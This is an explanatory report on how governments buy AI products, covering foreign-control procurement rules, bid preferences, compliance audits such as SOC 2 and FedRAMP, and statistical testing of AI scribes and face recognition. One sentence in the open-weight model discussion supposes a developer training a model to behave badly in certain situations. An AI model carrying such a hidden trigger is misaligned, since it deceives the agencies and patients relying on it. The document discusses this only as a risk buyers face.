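The coalition also pointed out that the ban would exclude foreign components even when all government data stayed in a secure, compliant system. It warned that foreign regulators might cite the rule to justify keeping their own restrictions on American companies. The coalition's members sell to the government, so it has an interest in looser rules, but its first point holds if the aim is to protect data, because a component that never sends data abroad poses little threat to it.

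GSA's June version was closer to the aims behind the rule. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes its three tests. First, a US-incorporated company subject to US law should develop and run the model. Second, no foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of government data. Third, entities controlled by adversary governments could not develop or operate core components. The June version allowed incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components and published research, if they created no security risk or foreign control. Contractors had to "maximize use" of systems that met these tests, which is far more flexible than a ban but harder to enforce.

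The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It still contains terms on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contractors do not have to pass the foreign-control terms down to open-source components or to fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training code and data.

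The distinction makes some sense. Once a contractor runs an open-weight model on its own American servers, the foreign developer cannot read the government's data or switch the model off. The developer could still have trained the model to behave badly in certain situations, and outsiders have a better chance of finding this if they can inspect the training data. But the exception for fully open models will help few contractors, since hardly any of the strongest models are fully open.

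During the consultation, Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". He would be right if data protection were the only aim, but a government that also worries about hidden flaws in a model has a reason to care who trained it. Even then, it would often learn more from testing the model than from the developer's nationality.

### What local preference costs

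The best evidence on the cost of favouring some bidders comes from road building. California gave small businesses based in the state a 5% preference on road contracts that used only state money. If the lowest bid was $1 million, the state treated a qualifying firm's bid as $50,000 lower than it was. The firm could win with a bid of $1.04 million, and the state would pay the full amount.

*Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) compares contracts that had the preference with federally funded contracts, which did not. The state paid 3.8% more on contracts with the preference, mainly because large, low-cost firms bid less often when they expected to be at a disadvantage. The programme was for small firms as well as local ones, so it is not a pure test of local preference. The result is still relevant because a preference can raise prices even when a favoured firm does not win.

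Economic theory allows for the opposite result. McAfee and McMillan (1989), in *Government procurement and international trade*, showed that a modest preference for higher-cost domestic firms can save the buyer money, because foreign firms lower their prices to keep winning. The logic resembles Che's argument for under-rewarding quality. The saving depends on strong bidders competing despite the preference, and in California many of them did not. An AI company that sells worldwide can easily skip one province's tender, so Marion's result seems more likely to apply.

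Excluding non-local firms is usually worse than giving local firms extra points. In *Set-Asides and Subsidies in Auctions*, Athey, Coey and Levin (2013) studied US government timber sales, some of which were open only to small businesses. They estimated that these restrictions substantially reduced revenue and efficiency, and that subsidizing small bidders in open sales instead would have raised revenue and small firms' profits with little loss of efficiency.

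The benefits are harder to measure. Ferraz, Finan and Szerman (2015), in *Procuring Firm Growth*, found that Brazilian firms that won a government contract grew 2.2 percentage points faster in that quarter, and that 93% of the new hires came from unemployment or informal work. The growth outlasted the contracts. This is good evidence that public contracts help the firms that win them. It does not show how many jobs a country gains by choosing a domestic firm over a foreign one, because the money that covers the extra cost could have supported jobs elsewhere.

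*The Increasing Cost of Buying American* (Bombardini, Gonzalez-Lira and colleagues, 2024) estimates that long-standing US rules favouring American goods had created up to 100,000 jobs, at a cost of roughly $110,000 to $140,000 per job. Recently announced rules that require more domestic parts would create fewer jobs, at about $150,000 to $240,000 each. The cost per job rises because buyers have already made the easy switches to American goods.

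*Trade barriers in government procurement* (Mulabdic and Rotunno, 2022) found that governments favor domestic suppliers more than private companies do, although the gap has shrunk over time. It also found that trade agreements with procurement rules increased cross-border purchases of services but had little effect on purchases of goods. AI products are mostly services, so such agreements may matter more for them than for goods.

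All of this evidence comes from outside AI, and both the costs and the benefits could differ for AI. A road builder hires workers where the road is, but a scribe company can serve every clinic in Ontario with a few dozen staff and pay much of its revenue to a foreign model developer, so it probably creates fewer local jobs per dollar. But a first public contract may help a young software company win customers abroad, which a local road contract rarely does.

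### Choosing an instrument for each aim

If the aim is jobs, a price preference is usually better than points. A 5% preference on a $1 million contract can directly cost at most about $50,000, which officials can compare with the wages a local company would pay. Points for jobs can also work if the buyer calculates their dollar value before publishing the weights. A set-aside, which lets only local firms bid, makes sense mainly for small contracts that several local companies are capable of doing. It is risky for AI because the best product for a task may come from anywhere.

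Data residency works better as a mandatory requirement than as points. Patients don't benefit when a vendor stores only most of their records in Canada, or stores them abroad but has a strong local partnership. The buyer should check where the data goes, including to subcontractors, since Ontario's evaluators relied on vendors' own statements. However, a strict rule reduces the number of bidders and may exclude new models until their developers offer them from Canadian data centres. It also gives little protection against foreign court orders unless the buyer looks at who controls the servers, or encrypts the data and holds the keys itself.

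Europe's mix of minimum levels and points is the most promising approach to limiting foreign control, because dependence is a matter of degree. Almost every AI product relies on foreign chips, so a complete ban on foreign dependence would leave almost nothing to buy. A small province could skip most of the eight scores and ask each vendor how long its product would keep working if its main foreign supplier cut it off.

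The contract should guarantee a response time for on-site support and set a penalty for missing it. The buyer can give points for a faster guarantee, wherever the vendor is based. To check how well a system recognizes local accents and drug names, the buyer should test it with local speech.

Points for locality are especially hard to justify on an approved-supplier list because they can lift a weak product over the pass mark. A price preference for local vendors would have little effect on a list that barely scores price. The province could instead leave locality out of the total and show each vendor's ownership, data location and local staff on the list. A clinic that wanted to support an Ontario company could then choose one whose product had passed on quality.

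## Points for compliance documents

Compliance documents are a better reason to award points than a vendor's location. An AI scribe company that leaks recordings of medical visits does serious harm, even if its notes are accurate. But most of these documents describe how a company manages its systems and data, and contain little evidence that its product's output is accurate. A vendor can also earn as many points for signing a statement as for passing an audit if the criterion is loosely worded.

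### What each document covers

| Document | What a good one shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| **SOC 2 Type 2 report** | Which security controls an outside accountant tested over several months, and which ones failed | Whether the AI's output is right |
| **ISO 27001 certificate** | That the company has a working system for managing security risks | Test results for individual controls |
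| **HITRUST certificate** | That an assessor checked the company against detailed security requirements, often for healthcare | Whether the product is clinically accurate |
| **Threat risk assessment** | Weaknesses an attacker could use, and how serious they are | Whether the company fixed them |
| **Privacy impact assessment** | What personal information the product collects and who receives it | Whether staff follow the plan |
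| **Model or system card** | How a developer built and tested a model, and its known limits | How a product built on the model behaves |
| **Bias policy** | What the company intends to do about unfair results | Error rates for different groups of people |

arc42's *SOC 2*, a guide for software architects, explains that a company audited under SOC 2 receives an accountant's report, not a certificate. Customers have to read the report to learn what the accountant found. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) divides into security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

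A company can leave most of these categories out. ANS (2025), a British IT provider, has a Type 2 report on its managed services that covers only security. An official who ticked a box marked "SOC 2" would not know that the audit had left out the privacy criteria. A report can also exclude the company's suppliers. If a scribe company sends its recordings to another firm's language model, the audit may not cover how that firm handles them, which may be what worries a patient most.

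Processing integrity sounds closest to accuracy, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and correctly. For a scribe, an auditor might check that the company has a procedure for reviewing notes and that its staff follow it. The auditor would not normally test the scribe on a thousand consultations and count how often it recorded the wrong drug.

Model cards describe output, but often that of a different product from the one on sale. An AI scribe company may take a general-purpose model and add its own instructions, medical vocabulary and filters, each of which can change the notes. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, from a group that researches AI evaluation, therefore recommends a dated record linking the developer's card to the exact configuration that the buyer evaluated. Without that record, a card can mislead buyers even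 if everything in it is true, because the vendor may have switched to a newer model.

US federal policy treats cards as a starting point. According to TAIRC, one White House memo (M-26-04) requires agencies that buy language models to obtain the available cards, along with an acceptable-use policy, user resources and a way to give feedback. Another (M-25-22) directs agencies to test AI products themselves as far as practicable.

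### Four strengths of evidence

A vendor can support the same claim with evidence of very different strength. The table uses the example of a claim that a scribe works equally well for patients with different accents.

| Strength of evidence | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Attestation** | The vendor signs a statement that the claim is true |
| **Document supplied** | The vendor sends a bias policy or test report, and an official records that it arrived |
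| **Document read and checked** | A qualified evaluator reads the test report and decides whether it supports the claim |
| **Independent test** | Someone the vendor does not control plays the scribe recordings of varied speakers and compares the errors |

Somebody has to read the compliance documents that suppliers submit. In *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, the audit firm Linford & Co describes a client that had hired an outside software developer that claimed to have a SOC 2 report. When the auditors read the document with the client, they found a description of the system, a list of controls and management's assurance that the controls worked, but no accountant's opinion. The developer had written the whole document itself. A buyer that only recorded which documents had arrived would have given the developer full marks.

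Even a genuine test report may not support the vendor's claim. Ontario plans to verify people's identities with facial recognition when they register for online government services. The ministry in charge had the vendor's test results, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the sample was too small and did not represent the province's population. The ministry had not addressed these gaps, so some groups could face more rejections or delays.

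Independent tests can be flawed too. A buyer may choose unrepresentative cases or measure the wrong thing, and TAIRC points out that independence removes a conflict of interest but does not fix a weak design. Some tests are only partly independent, such as Ontario's, in which the vendors ran the scribes unobserved.

Some claims are impractical to test from outside the company. A buyer cannot tell from a scribe's notes whether the company deletes recordings after 30 days or cancels an employee's access on the day they leave. For these claims, the best evidence is probably an auditor's report that somebody has read. But anyone with a recording and a clinician can test the scribe's accuracy.

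### How to write the scoring rule

Suppose a tender gives 20 points for "adequate controls to protect patient data" and receives four bids. Vendor P signs a statement that it has such controls. Vendor Q sends a SOC 2 report that it wrote itself. Vendor R sends a real Type 2 report that covers its scribe. Vendor S sends a similar report and the results of a penetration test, in which an outside firm tried to break into the system.

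All four bidders have told the buyer that their controls are adequate. If the rubric, the guide evaluators use to assign points, covers only whether a bid meets the requirement, each bidder can receive 20 points. P, which spent the least, could then score as well as S, and S would have little reason to pay for a test next time.

A stricter rubric might look like this, with invented point values:

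| Evidence | Points | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement, promise of a later report, or a document without an independent assessor's conclusion | 0 | P, Q |
| Valid ISO 27001 certificate that covers the scribe | 8 | – |
| Type 2 report that covers the scribe, with no serious unresolved problems | 14 | R |
| The same report, plus a recent penetration test by a firm the buyer accepts | 20 | S |

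The rubric should also specify which product and suppliers a report must cover, how old the report can be and who may issue it. For AI, it should list the controls that evaluators need to find, such as limits on who can change the model's instructions and testing of new versions before the company releases them. Ontario's evaluators did not look for such controls.

Evaluators should look at how serious each problem in a compliance document is and whether the vendor has fixed it, rather than take off points for every exception. A strict auditor finds more exceptions than a careless one, so taking off points for each would give vendors a reason to hire the careless one. Threat assessments raise the same difficulty, because a long list of weaknesses may mean either a bad product or a thorough assessor.

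All this takes time and expertise, and a buyer with 30 bidders may not have enough of either. It could read reports only from bidders that would otherwise be approved. It could also require more from vendors of riskier systems, as the Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* recommends for American police, courts and prisons. For every AI system, the guide recommends requiring documents on testing, known failures and bias. For systems that pose a substantial risk, it adds a pilot and independent validation of the vendor's claims.

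### Whether certificates predict performance

Buyers sometimes treat a certificate as a sign of a generally well-run company, and hope that its product is better too. This works only if good vendors are more likely than bad ones to have the certificate. By Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief,

odds that a certified vendor is good = odds that any vendor is good × P(certificate | good) / P(certificate | bad).

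A certificate that every vendor can get doesn't help the buyer tell good vendors from bad ones. Attestations are almost as uninformative. In Ontario, even vendors that sent no outside security report had declared that they had the necessary documents. If bad vendors are keener than good ones to get a certificate, and so hold it more often, having it is a warning sign.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this for a well-known website seal. Companies paid TRUSTe or its rival BBBOnLine for a privacy seal to show on their sites. Edelman checked about half a million popular websites for seals and compared the results with ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each sign-up form a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found to check them for spyware.

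| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with seal | Untrustworthy, without seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

TRUSTe's fraction in the formula was about 0.45, so knowing that a site had its seal cut the odds that the site was trustworthy by more than half. Sites with the seal were still less likely to be trustworthy after Edelman controlled for popularity and type, and also when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which could fail the tests in more ways.

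TRUSTe relied mainly on information that sites supplied about themselves and reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Its members look better in the table, but with only three bad sites, the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter process was slow, and BBBOnLine later closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have got worse over time. SiteAdvisor rated none of its 28 members in January 1998 as untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This comparison assumes that sites which behaved badly later had always done so. Edelman argues that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which then attracted companies with something to hide.

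TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study circulated, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. These figures suggest that the process had some effect, but not that the certified sites were safe. A better objection is that TRUSTe's rules did not restrict junk mail or spyware, so Edelman was testing the seal against something it did not cover. He also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

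The study is more useful to AI buyers because the privacy seal didn't cover what the test measured. Web users took the seal as a sign of good behaviour in general, and an official makes a similar mistake by taking a security certificate as a sign of accurate notes.

Website seals from 2006 are weak evidence about SOC 2 reports, because SOC 2 reports are written by licensed accountants who can lose their licences. There is little good evidence on whether audited companies suffer fewer breaches. A simple comparison would mislead, because companies that hold valuable data are more likely both to pay for an audit and to attract attackers.

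### Two disputed audits

Companies paid TRUSTe to certify them, and they usually pay their own security auditors too. Two cases reported in 2026 show what can go wrong with this arrangement.

Delve, a start-up founded by two MIT dropouts, sells software that automates compliance work. In March 2026 the pseudonymous writer DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced false evidence and wrote conclusions that audit firms simply signed. The founders deny this, calling the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory.

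If the allegations are true, some of Delve's customers may have bought worthless reports in good faith. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal liability may fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications. A public buyer would find it hard to spot such a report without others to compare it with, but an evaluator with reports from several bidders might notice that different auditors had used identical wording about different companies.

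The second case involves FedRAMP, which reviews cloud services for US federal agencies. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, FedRAMP in 2020 began reviewing Microsoft's GCC High, a version of Office for sensitive government data. It asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. After three years, 18 technical sessions and 480 hours of review, FedRAMP still did not have the diagrams and ended the review.

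A new team restarted the review in 2024 and examined two of the many services in the package. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway that December, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Agencies had been free to use it during the review, and by then refusing approval would have disrupted several of them.

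Microsoft hired the outside assessors. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that two of these firms had privately admitted struggling to get enough information from Microsoft. One of them, Kratos, stands by its assessment and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its negotiator blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, sees no inherent conflict of interest for assessors who meet professional standards.

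The FedRAMP case is more troubling for a buyer that takes documents seriously. Its officials read the paperwork and noticed what was missing, but that made little difference once refusal had become too disruptive.

The government has also changed what it says the approval means. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, a 2024 memo from the White House budget office (OMB), called for an expert programme that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of vendors. The General Services Administration now says FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves. Few agencies have the staff to do that well, so many will probably treat the approval as proof of security.

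### The case for paperwork

One advantage of compliance documents over most alternatives is that many buyers can share them. A small town that cannot send inspectors to a cloud provider can read the report of an auditor who went. *Cloud Security*, a January 2024 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that 24 large US agencies had used FedRAMP authorisations 1,478 times by April 2023. About 300 services were approved at the time, so on average about five agencies relied on each review.

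Written claims also create legal risk for a vendor that lies. In 2021 the US Justice Department said it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that knowingly misrepresent their cybersecurity. In December 2025 the department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about the security of a cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

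Even an attestation without supporting evidence is worth collecting, because the government can sue if it is false. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a start-up with 12 employees may have little money to recover. The possibility of a lawsuit therefore justifies requiring a signed attestation, but not awarding points for it.

Vendors can also mislead buyers in live demonstrations. Prosecutors allege that the former Accenture employee told colleagues to hide the true state of the system during demonstrations to its assessors. A buyer that replaced all its paperwork with demonstrations could miss problems that an accurate document would have revealed.

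Asking for documents can also expose missing controls. A FedRAMP reviewer told Justice Department officials that the team had found a problem each time it had managed to look inside Microsoft's system. Ontario's request for security documents exposed gaps too, though the answers had little effect on the scores.

### What the documents cost vendors

The drawback is cost, which falls hardest on small companies. GAO questioned 13 cloud vendors about getting FedRAMP approval between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaging about $1.5 million. One vendor's figure of roughly $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business put its total at $3 million, including staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Agencies that sponsored vendors reported spending $12,000 to $706,000 on each approval.

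These are estimates from a few companies, and FedRAMP has changed since then. Some of the money may well have made products safer, since two vendors had to change how they encrypted data. Another vendor had to rewrite all its security documents to fit FedRAMP's templates, and it is hard to see how that improved security.

A SOC 2 report costs far less. Delve charged as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for a package that included a Type 2 report and ISO 27001, according to *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by another compliance company, Captain Compliance. The post describes these prices as far below those of traditional auditors.

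If a proper audit costs a scribe company $40,000 a year, including staff time, a company with 4,000 doctors as customers pays $10 per doctor, while a new one with 50 pays $800. Points for a SOC 2 report therefore favour established companies, whether or not their scribes are better. A new company also has to wait, however much it spends, because an auditor needs several months of records to see whether its controls work.

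FSCAC, a committee that advises the US government on cloud security, considered one remedy in a draft memo on its 2024 priorities. Small vendors could build on the approved security controls of large cloud providers and pay for an assessment of only what they add. This would suit most scribe companies, which already rent their servers, provided somebody checks what happens to patients' data where the vendor's system connects to the cloud provider's.

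Buyers can also ask for the expensive documents later. A province could score bids on evidence that small companies can afford, then require each successful bidder to supply a Type 2 report before it handles any patient data. A new company could get more time if it used the scribe only on simulated consultations until it had the report. Ontario let vendors promise documents later, which would have been reasonable on those terms because a vendor that broke its promise could not have started work.

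## Points for accuracy

Compliance documents rarely show whether an AI system's output is right, so the buyer has to test the output. Before awarding points, the buyer must decide which errors matter and how many cases to check. Giving accuracy a larger weight does little good if the test has so few cases that the scores depend mostly on chance.

### Types and severity of errors

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025), Draper, Cox and colleagues sort a scribe's errors into three types. An omission leaves out something from the consultation, such as the patient's smoking. A hallucination adds something nobody mentioned, such as "no chest pain" when chest pain never came up. A factual inaccuracy contradicts the recording, for instance by giving one week of symptoms instead of one year.

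The researchers ran eight recordings of acted consultations through seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Four doctors then rated each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal).

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type with an average rating of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 83.8% | 5.3% |
| Factual inaccuracy | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| Hallucination | 7.8% | 18.8% |

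Omissions were typically less serious than hallucinations, but they were so common that they made up 60% of the serious errors. A buyer that checked only for hallucinations would miss most of the serious errors.

A single percentage can hide that danger. Suppose a medical note contains 300 words and punctuation marks. Scribe A leaves three commas out of every note, while Scribe B writes nine perfect notes out of ten and names the wrong drug in the tenth. Scribe A is 99% accurate and Scribe B is 99.97% accurate, so a buyer that scored these percentages would choose Scribe B, even though one in ten of its notes names the wrong drug.

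*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that records patients' medication histories from both speech and video. The scribe got 98% of 2,160 data points right, but its 46 errors included wrong drug names and strengths.

The unit of measurement also matters, because the share of notes with a serious error is more useful to a doctor than the share of wrong words or sentences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites work by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations significant, or about one significant hallucination per 155 sentences. If such errors fell at random, about 12% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

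Buyers can also weight errors by severity, though the result depends on the scale. Draper and colleagues calculate two totals. One is the sum of the doctors' ratings. The other is the sum of *eʷ* − *e*, where *w* is an error's average rating, so serious errors count for much more. Suppose one scribe makes ten errors rated 2, such as writing a drug's brand name instead of its generic name, and another makes a single error rated 4. The first scribe looks five times worse on the simple total (20 against 4) but slightly better on the exponential one (46.7 against 51.9).

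Even the second scale adds all errors together, so 32 brand-name slips outweigh one fatal error. A safer approach is to count serious errors separately and use minor ones only to choose between products that make few serious errors.

### False alarms, missed cases and differences between groups

Many AI systems sort cases instead of writing text. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. One system flags 150 claims, 75 of them fraudulent. It makes 100 mistakes, because it flags 75 honest claims and misses 25 frauds. A second system flags nothing and misses all 100 frauds, so it also makes 100 mistakes, and both systems are 99% accurate.

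Two other measures, precision and recall, distinguish the systems. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, which is 50% for the first system. Recall is the share of fraudulent claims that a system finds, which is 75% for the first system and zero for the second. Improving one often worsens the other, so the Open Contracting Partnership advises buyers to ask technical experts what each kind of error would mean in practice.

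Face-recognition software makes this trade-off by giving each pair of photos a similarity score and reporting a match if the score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones. Patrick Grother, who runs face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that one percentage therefore cannot describe an algorithm's accuracy.

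*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, shows how much the threshold matters. The laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search photos of people they have detained. With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 99.9% of searches. At a threshold of 0.9, it found the right person in 91.9% of searches and made no false matches. At 0.8, it made false matches, which were distributed very unevenly.

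| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | False match when the person was not in the database, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 98% | 4.0% |
| Black | 87% | 5.5% |

The software was best at finding Asian people, but it falsely matched them 100 times as often as white people. The average false match rate for Black people obscures a difference between women (9.9%) and men (0.4%). A buyer that asked only for overall accuracy would not see these differences.

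Differences like these can be large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in NIST's tests, the false-positive rate is often more than 100 times higher for the worst-served group than for the best-served one, while the absolute gap is often below one percentage point. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test gives a figure of about 25,000 police searches a month on the British database, so even a 1% false-positive rate could produce up to 250 false matches a month. Trained officers review the results before anyone acts on them, which reduces the harm but depends on the officers noticing the mistakes.

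### How many cases to test

Ontario relied on two test recordings. A scribe that makes a serious error in 30% of consultations would get through both with no such error about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%).

If a product's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* recordings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as implausible if it would produce an error-free result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest plausible rate, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is 30 or more.

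| Recordings without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% | Chance if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero | 5% |

A larger test gives the buyer much more confidence, but demanding a perfect result becomes unreasonable. With 100 recordings, a good product with a true rate of 1% would fail 63% of the time. The buyer could instead allow up to two serious errors in 100 recordings. The chance of passing is then the chance of zero errors, plus the chance of one, plus the chance of two:

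P(pass) = (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ + 4,950*p*²(1 − *p*)⁹⁸

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 42% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

This rule works well for a single product, but less well for a list. If 20 vendors all had a true rate of 5%, two or three would pass on average, with about a 92% chance that at least one would. A buyer that wants to keep such products off a long list needs more recordings or a stricter rule.

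Checking 100 notes from each of 20 vendors, or 2,000 notes in all, would take one clinician about nine weeks at ten minutes a note. The buyer can save much of this time by no longer checking a product once it makes its third serious error, because the product has already failed. On average, this happens after 30 notes for a product with a 10% error rate and after ten notes for one with a 30% rate.

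Weights for accuracy also work less well when the test is small. Suppose one scribe makes serious errors in 5% of consultations and another in 15%, and the buyer scores them by counting these errors. On two recordings, they tie 68% of the time, the better scribe wins 25% of the time and the worse one wins 7% of the time. On 100 recordings, the better scribe wins about 99% of the time. If Ontario had raised the weight of accuracy from 4% to 40% but kept its two recordings, luck would have had a much larger effect on vendors' totals.

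All these calculations assume that the recordings are a fair sample of real consultations. In the test by Draper and colleagues, the scribes made a median of zero errors on a consultation about headaches and five on one about a rash. The doctor in the headache case gave a clear diagnosis, while the doctor in the rash case was unsure and wanted more tests. Even a hundred recordings of straightforward headaches would therefore be a poor test.

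### Ontario's identity-verification service

Small samples are an even bigger problem when a buyer wants to compare groups of people. The auditor criticised the test results for Ontario's face-recognition service for online registration. The service comes from Interac, a Canadian payments company. Users take a live video of themselves and smile or move their face to prove they are real, and the software compares the face with their identity documents.

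The vendor's November 2022 report covered a test on 214 people. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the report described the group as "too small" and not diverse enough. A second report, from February 2023, covered a test of whether the software could detect fakes. That test included only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. When the auditor examined the service in 2025, the ministry had no plan for more representative testing.

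If a group made up a tenth of the 214 people, it had about 21 members. Even if the software had verified all of them correctly, its true error rate for that group could plausibly be as high as 13%. To lower this figure to 3%, the vendor would need about 100 people from each group.

How a vendor selects its test subjects can matter as much as how many it has. The National Physical Laboratory's sample of 401 people included 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, and it photographed most of them repeatedly in different conditions. It warned that a smaller sample would have made differences between groups harder to detect.

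The ministry says it has since planned a gradual launch with testing by diverse users, and that people can verify their identity in person instead. In-person verification is a good remedy for people the software wrongly rejects, but it doesn't prevent the software from accepting impostors.

### Offline and live tests

Vendors in Ontario's tender ran the test recordings out of the evaluators' sight, which matters because many AI products give slightly different answers each time. If a scribe names the wrong drug in 60% of its runs on a recording, a vendor that runs it three times and submits the best note will submit the wrong drug only if all three runs get it wrong. If the runs are independent, this happens 0.6³ = 22% of the time. With *k* independent runs, the buyer sees an error rate of *pᵏ* instead of *p*.

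Real runs are not fully independent. If a doctor mumbles the drug's name, the scribe may mishear it every time, in which case running it again will not help. The formula therefore probably overstates what a vendor can gain from repeated runs. A vendor that edits the note by hand, however, can remove every error.

In a live test, evaluators play the recording and collect the note as soon as the scribe produces it, which prevents both tricks. The vendor could still tune its product to recordings it knew in advance, so the buyer should keep them hidden. The buyer should also run each recording several times and use the average or lowest score.

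The Ontario auditor recommended live demonstrations, which would have made the results more trustworthy, but a demonstration that uses only two recordings is still a small test. The buyer could instead open an ordinary customer account and run 100 hidden recordings itself. This would be cheaper and probably better, and it would test the same product that doctors get.

The buyer can write test cases that target known weaknesses. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a test of whether two scribes would copy an interpreter's mistakes into the notes, using five scripted consultations in Spanish and English with 20 deliberate mistakes. A province could write similar scripts with two drugs that sound alike, or with a patient who gives one dose and then corrects it. It should report the results for such cases separately, because they are harder than normal consultations.

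Trials in clinics are the most realistic test. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, tried five companies' AI scribes before it chose one, according to the American Hospital Association's *3 Takeaways from Cleveland Clinic's AI Scribe Pilot Process and System Selection*. But each product in such a trial is used with different patients, so the comparison is less exact than one using the same recordings. Trials also expose patients to products that may be bad, so they make more sense as a second step.

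### Comparisons of AI scribes

Draper and colleagues found that all seven scribes made errors, but some made far more than others. The median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products. Four scribes added a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed. These products are now out of date, but the size of the differences suggests that accuracy could distinguish well between bids if buyers measured it properly.

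A coarse scale can hide such differences. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for Canadian primary care. All six left something out, yet three received "excellent" for their medical notes and the other three "good". An official who converted these grades into points would see little reason to prefer any one product.

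Researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large public health system, recorded five acted consultations and had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from the recordings. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

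The clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' in all five cases. Federal Practitioner reports that in a case about back pain, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50, compared with 20.3 for the scribes'. The gap was wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks, so a buyer that tests scribes only on clear recordings will overestimate how well they work in a busy clinic.

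This result looks much worse than that of Draper and colleagues, who concluded that scribes summarise consultations with high accuracy. But Draper and colleagues counted errors against a transcript, while much of the VA score was for qualities such as organisation and brevity. The VA's clinicians also wrote their notes from recordings, with no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual.

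Neither test covered the notes after doctors had corrected them. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University, told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the patient's record. This is a serious gap, because the main defence of using imperfect scribes is that clinicians review their drafts.

The VA's test was part of a competition called a tech sprint. MeriTalk lists 15 finalists in the note-taking track. According to FedScoop, the department announced that it intended to give contracts to two winners, Abridge and Nuance, without another competition. Fierce Healthcare's *VA plans to roll out Abridge and Knowtex AI tech* reports that the VA later picked Abridge and Knowtex for use across its health system, after companies demonstrated their products at a VA innovation centre.

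Testing products before buying them was sensible, but contract terms prevented the researchers from reporting results by vendor, so doctors and other public buyers cannot tell whether the chosen scribes wrote the best notes. Before inviting bids, a buyer should reserve the right to publish each product's results. Vendors may dislike this, but it would save other hospitals from repeating the test.

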